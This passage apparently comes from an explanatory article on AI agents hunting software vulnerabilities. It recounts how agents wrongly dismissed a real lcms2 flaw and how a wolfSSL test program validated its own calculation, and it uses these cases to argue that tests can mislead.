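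After this failure, Agarwal added a practical testing stage before disclosure. A second search of OpenSSL with the revised method found a real flaw, which received an official vulnerability number. The new stage may not be why the second search succeeded, because Agarwal had also changed the agents' instructions and learned from the first attempt.

Unanimous rejection was also unreliable. In lcms2, a library that handles colours in images, agents dismissed a real flaw because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger it. Another agent, assigned to look for ways the flaw might matter, found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough.

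Tests can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a program written to demonstrate a leak detected its own calculation instead of anything the library did, and so confirmed a flaw it hadn't tested. Similarly, a test for the invoice bug could pass while the real program still prints the wrong day, if the test calculates the Tokyo date with its own copy of the date code.
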